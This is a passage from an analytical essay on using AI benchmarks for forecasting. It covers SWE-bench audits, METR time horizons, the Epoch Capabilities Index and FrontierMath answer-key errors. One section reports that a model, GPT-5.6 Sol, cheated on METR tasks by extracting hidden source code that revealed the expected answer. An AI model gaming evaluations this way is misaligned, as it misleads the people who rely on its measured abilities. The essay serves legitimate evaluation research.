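OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* points to a possible commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. Even if so, anyone can check OpenAI's examples of faulty tests. The withdrawal itself was a problem for forecasters, because the best published score for 2026 now depended partly on how many companies followed OpenAI's advice. Epoch AI's independent results also became harder to compare over time. Its *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade of the testing software that same month, after which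 scores rose significantly.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 longer and more realistic tasks from 41 projects, and says that people checked every task. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

On the 731 public tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. (Deng and Da report only that scores were below 45%, presumably for a different set of models.) OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public set), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about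 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

These are shares of the whole public set, so the comparable figure is 16.4%, not 59.4%. By OpenAI's own numbers, the proportion of broken tasks was nearly twice as high in the replacement as in the original benchmark, although the audits used different methods. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so limited that an incomplete fix could pass.

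Most of the 57-point rise was probably still real. The bad tasks were there from the start, so they don't explain why later models did so much better, and OpenAI had found much less contamination than in Verified. A forecaster would have learned something from the score about whether models were getting better at programming, but not whether the best model was at 70% or 80% of what a perfect programmer could do.

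### Clean tasks and real work

Even a flawless SWE-bench would differ from a programmer's job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the automated tests, and decided whether they would accept them. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

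Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR counts 68% approval as a score of 100%, and a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than on the automated tests. About half of the models' fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

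METR doesn't claim that models can't do better. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after criticism, and better prompting might remove many of the faults.

Forecasters could correct for a constant gap by predicting the benchmark score and subtracting 24 points. If the gap widened, that correction would become too small. METR estimates that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. There is therefore strong evidence of a gap but only weak evidence that it is growing.

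One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. METR's reviewers also looked at fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a good fix. With so few tasks, though, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's engineers also checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's reviewers checked whether the tests had actually rejected one. These can differ because a fix that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway.

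The tasks are also narrow. According to Brand and Denain, about 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium bugs in Python projects without help, so a forecast of the score is at best a forecast of that ability.

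Most academic benchmarks resemble real work less than SWE-bench does. Bean and colleagues used a keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers to select 445 benchmarks from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers reported statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Although 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested.

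These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed that it was. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified, and forecasters use several of those.

### What public benchmarks offer

A new dataset can still have these faults. Specialists designed SWE-bench Pro to improve on its predecessor, but it turned out to have more bad tasks. People know about them because the tasks were public and many companies cared about the results. A private dataset from a small team could have just as many errors without anyone outside the team finding them.

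Public benchmarks also give forecasters a trend to extrapolate. In late 2024, a forecaster could look up a year of SWE-bench scores from many developers. A new benchmark starts with no trend, although its builders can supply part of one by running old models on it. The builders also have to pay for every test, whereas companies pay to test their own models on famous benchmarks. Policymakers are also more likely to take notice of a score if they have heard of the test.

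Several of the forecasts for 2025 came close, which shows that people can predict scores on public benchmarks reasonably well a year ahead. But a forecaster can do this by correctly guessing how hard companies will tune for the benchmark, so accurate forecasts don't refute the argument at the start of this section about what the scores mean.

A better answer is to combine many benchmarks. Kearns argues from the law of large numbers that, although each test of mathematics has its own faults, these should tend to cancel out across enough tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark so that a formula's predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the index can compare two models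 that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and it can continue to track progress after individual benchmarks saturate, provided that harder ones are added.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their combined ability figures could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model, even though METR's horizon is also mostly about software. Six individual benchmarks did better than the combined figures, but each had data on at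 most 13 models.

Ho and colleagues also tried the method as a forecasting tool. They extended the trend from before September 2024, a date they chose because it was the hardest case. The resulting estimate for the following year was only slightly too low, even though reasoning models arrived right after that date.

However, combining benchmarks removes only the errors that they don't share. If each of *n* benchmarks has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, then the error of their average has a standard deviation of

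*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With 41 benchmarks and no correlation, this is 0.16*σ*. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.47*σ*, and adding more benchmarks could not bring it below 0.45*σ*. The index has the same weakness, although it isn't a simple average.

Some correlation seems inevitable. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism, and the same companies tune their models for many of them. Kearns argues that standard statistical models of this general kind tend to measure the size of a language model, because size affects every score. Progress appears to speed up in 2024 on both the index and METR's horizon, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, suggests that a shared measurement error might explain this.

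The index is also awkward to forecast. Epoch AI refits it whenever new results arrive, which can slightly change a model's value even if nobody has retested the model, and may later revise the scale. A highly specialized model can get a low value despite being very good at its subject, so anyone interested in one ability would do better with a benchmark for that ability, or with Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

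### When to use an existing benchmark

An existing benchmark is usually the better choice for a forecast of a year or two if the best score is in the middle of the range and an independent tester runs the leading models with the same software. An audit of the answer key also helps the forecaster determine the highest achievable score. SWE-bench Verified was a reasonable target in August 2024, when GPT-4o solved about a third of its tasks, but a bad one by early 2026. For questions about the overall pace of AI progress, an index is better than any single benchmark.

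A new dataset makes more sense when the forecast will probably outlast existing benchmarks, when none of them covers the ability being forecast, or when a decision depends so heavily on that ability that a few points gained by tuning would matter. Its builders need enough money to check the answer key thoroughly and to test old and new models in the same way. Otherwise, the dataset may have the faults of SWE-bench Pro without the scrutiny that exposed them.

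## Choosing what to measure and how hard to make it

Anyone building a new dataset has to choose which ability to forecast and which tasks will represent it. "Chemistry" could mean answering exam questions, planning a synthesis or working out why a reaction failed, and a system may do one of these well years before it can do another. The makers of Retort, the imaginary chemistry benchmark, should start by describing a population of tasks, such as the problems a chemist at a drug company meets in an ordinary month, and then draw their 400 items from it. If they just collect problems that are easy to write and grade, forecasts of the Retort score will only predict how well AI does on problems of that kind.

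Starting from a question about the world helps in choosing what to measure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) begins with questions such as whether AI can move from narrow tasks to whole jobs, then looks for relevant tests. Remote Labor Index, for example, uses real projects from freelancing sites, and people compare the AI's work with a human's. Andon Café is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. The café is a realistic test, but it provides little evidence for forecasting because there is only one, and its revenue depends on its location as well as how it is managed.

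### What Open Philanthropy asked for

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them act, for instance by browsing the web or running commands. It offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project and gave out $25 million in total. It was concerned that existing scores weren't bringing people with opposite views of AI any closer to agreement. In the 2022 tournament, skeptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so neither group would have had to change its mind when the results came in.

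Open Philanthropy's call prioritized construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. For construct validity, it preferred tasks from real professions and held games to a higher standard, because people draw very different conclusions from the same level of chess play. The hardest tasks had to be consequential, meaning that it would matter if a machine could do them, and had to take a typical expert at least a few hours. The call's extreme example of such a task was the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.

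A continuous scale is one on which scores rise gradually as systems improve. Open Philanthropy said it didn't know how to guarantee this, since several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50%. It suggested partial credit, measures with no obvious maximum, and easier tasks taken from the harder ones. For example, an agent that sends a fraudulent email to steal a password has to research the target, write the message and copy a login page, and each step can be a separate task.

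The million-dollar test shows how these criteria can conflict. Passing it would be highly consequential, but the score would stay at zero until some system succeeded, possibly by luck, and a forecaster would learn almost nothing in the meantime.

Open Philanthropy also wrote the criteria to help people agree about AI, which isn't quite the same as giving them something to forecast. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for the call, treats low cost, low variance and objective grading as properties a builder may sacrifice. A forecast target can be expensive, but it needs objective grading, because people who disagree about whether a system passed will also disagree about whose forecast was right.

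A second call in early 2025 covered evaluation more broadly, but for new benchmarks it concentrated on abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. The 2023 call required the hardest tasks to take a typical expert a few hours. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* said that builders would probably need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also made fine-grained scoring an optional extra instead of a priority. This combination was probably a mistake for forecasting, since scores on very hard tasks with pass-or-fail grading tend to stay near zero and then jump. It makes more sense for Open Philanthropy's own purpose, which was to get unambiguous evidence of danger.

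### Human baselines

According to Open Philanthropy, o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, while experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. The experts' score is a *human baseline*, the result that people of stated skill get on the same items under stated conditions. The 87.7% means little without this baseline, which shows that o3 did better than the specialists and gives forecasters a more meaningful threshold than a round number.

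The human baseline depends heavily on who takes the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared how long different people took to fix the same problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. An AI system that matches the contractor is useful for estimating when AI could do a new hire's work, but such a system is still far from replacing the maintainer.

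A dataset's builders should record who provided the human baselines, what those people already knew about the task, and what tools, time and pay they had. Open Philanthropy wanted baselines from novices as well as professionals when the danger was that AI might help a novice do a professional's work.

### Precision at different scores

The logistic curve that describes a whole benchmark also works for a single item. The probability that a system answers the item correctly is

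*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve.

Forecasters see a score and want to know the ability behind it. Suppose a test has *n* items of equal difficulty. Chance gives the score a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). As before, the score rises with ability at a rate of *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the standard error of the ability estimate:

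1 / (*a*√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)))

With 400 items and *a* = 2, this is 0.05 at a score of 50% and about 0.115 at a score of 95%, or 2.3 times as much. At 99% it is 0.25. The formula is symmetrical, so a test so hard that the score is 5% is as uninformative as one so easy that the score is 95%.

This is easy to miss because the score itself gets more precise near the top. Its standard error falls from 2.5 percentage points at 50% to 1.1 points at 95%, but not enough to offset the flatter curve.

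Chance isn't the only source of error, and the other errors don't necessarily shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose a more helpful prompt adds two percentage points to the score. That increase would look like a gain in ability of 0.04 at a score of 50%, but 0.21 at 95%. Adding more items doesn't reduce this kind of error.

### Bunched and spread difficulty

The builders can also choose how widely to spread the difficulty of the items. Take two tests with *a* = 2. In the bunched test, every item has a difficulty of 3. In the spread test, the difficulties run evenly from 0 to 6. The expected scores are:

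| Ability | Bunched test | Spread test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% |

On the bunched test, two units of progress raise the score from 12% to 88%, even though ability rises just as steadily as on the spread test. Jumps like those that troubled Open Philanthropy can occur simply because a test's items are all about equally hard.

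Suppose a forecaster knows that the best system's ability is 2 today and expects it to be between 2.5 and 5 in a year. On the bunched test, she has to forecast a score between 27% and 98%, which excludes little. On the spread test, her range is 42% to 82%. She doesn't know any more about AI in the second case; the spread test just turns the same uncertainty about ability into a smaller range of scores.

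The spread test's bigger advantage comes when the forecast is settled. If ability grows faster than she expected, the bunched test may not show by how much. On the bunched test, a system with an ability of 4.5 scores 95% and one with an ability of 6 scores nearly 100%, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference. On the spread test, they score 75% and 94%.

A spread test is less precise than a bunched test in the middle of the range, because many of its items are far too easy or far too hard for any given system to provide much information about its ability. At an ability of 3, a 400-item spread test has a standard error of about 0.087, compared with 0.05 for the bunched test, and would need three times as many items to match it. The bunched test is more precise as long as systems score between about 9% and 91% on it. It therefore suits a comparison of today's systems or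 a forecast for the next few months, but a forecast for a year or more needs a spread test.

Most items should be too hard for today's best system, because the best score can only rise. Easy items are still useful because older models' scores on them give forecasters a past trend to extend. Builders who keep only the items that current models fail lose that trend, and the remaining items may also be bunched at similar difficulty.

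All this assumes the builders know how hard each item is. They can estimate difficulty from the results of existing models, but this doesn't work for an item that every model fails. METR instead estimates difficulty from the time people need to complete an item.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues designed the time horizon partly because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Their original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. The shortest include picking out which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for a computer). One of the longest, which takes people about eight hours, is to make a trading simulation run 30 times as fast.

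To time the tasks, METR paid skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists with an average of about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human times and estimated the length themselves.

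Each model then attempted every task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the length of the task for people and *p* is the model's chance of success. This is the same curve as before, with log *t* as the difficulty, log *h* as the ability and *β* as the steepness. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. The model has a 50% chance when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

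Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a typical ratio for the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

The time horizon suits extrapolation because hours, unlike percentages, have no upper limit. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the leading models from 2019 to 2025 lay close to a straight line, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Extending that line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) by about the middle of 2029. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best measure available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

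A horizon doesn't describe how long an AI system can work on its own, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people about the same time can evidently differ a lot in difficulty for a model.

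Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, modelled the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Letting difficulty follow a flexible curve predicted the results better than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for AI. This makes going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing steadily.

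The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging only the successful attempts adds a bias, because it leaves out anyone who gives up, even after ten hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

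These errors matter less for the trend than for any single horizon. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would still be right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while none of the variations he tried changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. He couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and make the doubling time wrong too. Even so, forecasters can more reliably predict how many times the horizon will double than its value in hours.

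### Where the tasks ran out

The time horizon has no upper limit, but the task suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure. METR has expanded the suite to about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None takes more than 30 hours, and according to The Decoder only five take 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos and warned that its suite could not reliably measure longer horizons.

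The problem had already appeared in March, when METR's standard method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. METR then altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better than the model's actual ones.

This odd result arises because the formula predicts that a strong model will succeed almost every time on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there were too few long tasks to correct this. Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. For example, leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice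 of formula.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol brought a different problem in June. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon that METR (2026) calculated depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
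|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This is a problem for forecasters, who need the measurement to test the trend.

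Adding longer tasks to the suite would help, but timing people on them soon becomes impractical. Suppose the best horizon is 16 hours now and doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the plot. In a year it would be 128 hours. To locate the 50% point, the suite would also need tasks that the best model usually fails. With the *β* of 0.86 used above, a task that the model has a 20% chance of completing would take a person 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. Four people doing one such task each would take slightly more time than all the original attempts combined, and some of them would probably fail.

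### Longer tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence about abilities that could speed up AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

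These tasks have better construct validity for forecasting when AI will do research, since choosing a worthwhile experiment is part of a researcher's job. They are also riskier as forecast targets, because whether an evaluation is useful depends on who judges it, and a different group of judges next year could change the score even if the models did not change. The builders would have to keep some of the judges or have new judges also grade old answers.

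Data from inside AI companies suggest that the older measure was a poor guide to such work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At OpenAI, models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

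Part of that gap comes from the choice of people. The companies' researchers know their own code, and the contractors in METR's comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If the same ratio applies here, a gap of roughly two to eight times remains. The benchmark-based estimates are also indirect, because they convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons using a relationship derived from the models METR had measured.

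Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The difference in growth matters more to a forecaster than the size of the gap, because no fixed correction can account for it. But the finding is based on only a few months of data from one company, which changed its method during that period, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as the models improve.

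## Datasets written by commissioned experts or built on unsolved problems

Dataset builders can pay experts to write new problems and supply the answers, or they can collect unsolved problems and check any solutions AI systems produce. Epoch AI has done both in mathematics, with FrontierMath and FrontierMath Erdős.

### How mathematicians wrote FrontierMath

Epoch AI seems to have planned FrontierMath as a small project. An early advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, doesn't name FrontierMath but describes something very like it. Epoch AI sought up to three authors with a doctoral-level background in mathematics, who would each write 30 to 100 questions over four to six months. The pay was $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty, and Epoch AI expected a full-time author to earn about $10,000 a month. Authors also had to review one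 another's questions.

The project grew beyond that plan. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024, by which time more than 60 mathematicians had worked on it. They included professors, Fields Medal winners and people who write problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Every problem had to be new and unpublished. Its answer had to be something a program can check, such as a large whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and the chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. A model can reason at length and run Python code while it works, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer.

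Answers of this kind suit forecasting because nobody has to judge whether a proof is convincing. They also limit what the score can show, because mathematicians mostly publish proofs, and a model that finds the right number may not have a complete argument for it. Reviewers looked for problems that could be solved by shortcuts, but they were unlikely to foresee every shortcut.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research mathematics. Scientific American reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the existing problems, and Epoch AI moved on to Tier 4, with problems that would challenge even academic mathematicians. It paid $7,500 for each one that o4-mini couldn't solve, at least seven times the top rate in the original advertisement.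 Contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal. Epoch AI planned to finish the tier at a two-day meeting of several dozen mathematicians, who would each bring a problem based on a method from their own research and discuss it with colleagues in neighbouring fields.

Every problem has a known answer, so people can take the test too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced a contest to establish a human baseline, with 4.5 hours of problems, $150 for each participant and $10,000 in prizes.

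Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about one in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that this was similar to the error rate in other major machine learning benchmarks, and promised more review and more rewards for finding errors.

### The audit

A year later, Epoch AI still believed that the benchmark had few errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 7% at the original release, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answers in the key and faulty checking programs. By 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

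Epoch AI needed the figure to estimate how many problems current models could solve at all. The best score in a single run on Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%, but different models solve different problems, and the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Epoch AI therefore ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. The share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 39% after four and 46% after all 32, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Including every other run on file, from several companies' models, brought the total to 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that unlimited further runs would not raise this above 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but beyond the models available at the time.

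In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. After a human review, it published version 2 on 12 June, correcting 135 of the 350 problems and removing 12, so 42% of the original benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar.

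The audit undermines the earlier estimate of what models could do. If 57% of the problems had been solved and 42% were faulty, almost no sound problems were left unsolved, unless models had matched the answer key on many of the faulty ones. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Several of those ten may have had no correct answer that matched the key.

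### How the errors survived

The second review in 2024 measured how many errors reviewers found, which can be far lower than the number present. If the sample had errors in 42% of its problems, as the finished benchmark did, reviewers who found errors in 5% would have caught only about one in eight of the flawed problems. They probably caught a somewhat larger share, since Epoch AI added many problems after that review, but the 5% clearly did not measure how sound the answer key was.

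Checking such a problem properly is nearly as much work as solving it, which takes a specialist hours or days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead may make the same mistake as the author. Small mistakes also matter more here than in a published proof, where the theorem is often still true despite them. If the author makes a small mistake in the calculation, the reference answer is the wrong number, and the grading program rejects every correct answer.

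Some errors were in the checking program or the problem's wording rather than in the mathematics of the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three repairs from January 2026. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved one Tier 4 problem but got no credit because its checking program was faulty. Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its wording. The third problem, one of the few that are public, was not worded as its author intended, and several models had been giving 281718171540, the correct answer to the question as written.

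That last case suggests why the errors came to light so late. In 2024 the best models failed more than 98% of the problems, so another failure was no reason to doubt the answer key. When several strong models independently reach the same large number and the key has a different one, the key is probably wrong. The benchmark therefore became easier to audit as models improved enough to saturate it. Secrecy probably also delayed the discovery, because few outsiders could examine the problems, whereas anyone could look for faults in SWE-bench.

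An audit that relies on such disagreements will tend to miss errors that models share with the answer key, so its corrections will mostly raise scores, even if some scores should fall.

The $7,500 reward looks like another cause, because the model that screens the problems will almost certainly fail one whose listed answer is wrong. The effect is larger when the model is better. Suppose that 10% of draft problems are faulty and the builders keep only those that the model fails. Faulty problems then make up 12% of the remaining set if the model solves 20% of the sound drafts, and 36% if it solves 80%. Screening with o4-mini was fairly harmless, and Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate (19 of 50 problems, or 38%) than the other tiers (128 of 300, or 43%). Builders who screen with a much stronger model are likely to get a higher error rate.

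### What key errors do to the score

If a share *e* of the items is faulty, and a perfect solver has a probability *g* of giving the response that a faulty item's key accepts, the highest score that solver can expect is

1 − *e*(1 − *g*)

On a multiple-choice test *g* can be substantial. On FrontierMath luck contributes almost nothing, but a solver can sometimes work out what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. Taking *g* as zero gives the following:

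| Share of faulty items | Highest score for a correct solver | Share of sound items solved at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 7% | 93% | 54% |
| 10% | 90% | 56% |
| 42% | 58% | 86% |

The last row should worry a forecaster most. With 42% of the items faulty, a model that scores 50% has already solved most of the solvable items, even though its score looks like the middle of the range, where a benchmark is most informative. On the logistic curve from the earlier sections, its score rises with ability only about a quarter as fast as it would at 50% on a sound benchmark.

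The forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, about 41%, almost exactly. But if faulty problems limited the maximum score to 58%, the best model was solving about 70% of the sound problems, and neither the forecasters nor Epoch AI knew it. In October 2025, Epoch AI also cited its own projection that the score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which would have been impossible with a maximum of 58%. If solvers could guess the author's intention in a third of the faulty problems, the maximum would be 72%, and reaching 70% would have required a nearly perfect solver. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, but on version 2 of the dataset, so whether the projection came true depends on which version counts.

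Errors affect rankings much less than scores. Two models that solve 80% and 60% of the sound problems would score about 46% and 35% under the 58% ceiling. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, because both models lose points on the same faulty items. A company could therefore have used the original benchmark safely enough to choose between models, but a forecaster could not have relied on it to predict the score itself.

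### Fourteen months of Tier 4

Tier 4 had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025. Two are public, and Epoch AI tests models on the rest, which number 48 in the original version and 41 in version 2. These are some of the highest scores over its life:

| Date | Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
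| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |

The starting score of 6.25%, or three problems out of 48, comes from *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts it at about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro's record was one problem ahead of its nearest rival. The January repairs then credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem. With so few problems, each is worth more than two percentage points, so correcting one can change a score by as much as the gap between two companies' best models.

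The rise from 38% to 88% reflects both better models and corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the lower score, for GPT-5.4 Pro. Since 38% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, that model may have solved about 60% of the sound ones. On that rough estimate, corrections account for a little under half of the 50-point rise. The rest is consistent with the gap between models on version 2, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

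Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and did no worse on Tier 4, although mathematicians had rated the Tier 4 problems as far harder and earlier models had done much worse on them. Dataset builders who want a range of difficulty therefore cannot rely on experts' ratings to produce it.

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that collects published scores, lists a 100% result for GPT-6.1 Sol from Epoch AI's data at the end of September. A perfect score at least suggests that the corrected answer key is sound, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong answer by accident.

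Tier 4 thus lasted about 14 months, long enough for a one-year forecast. For nearly all of that time, however, forecasters used a maximum score that nobody had measured correctly.

### Building on unsolved problems

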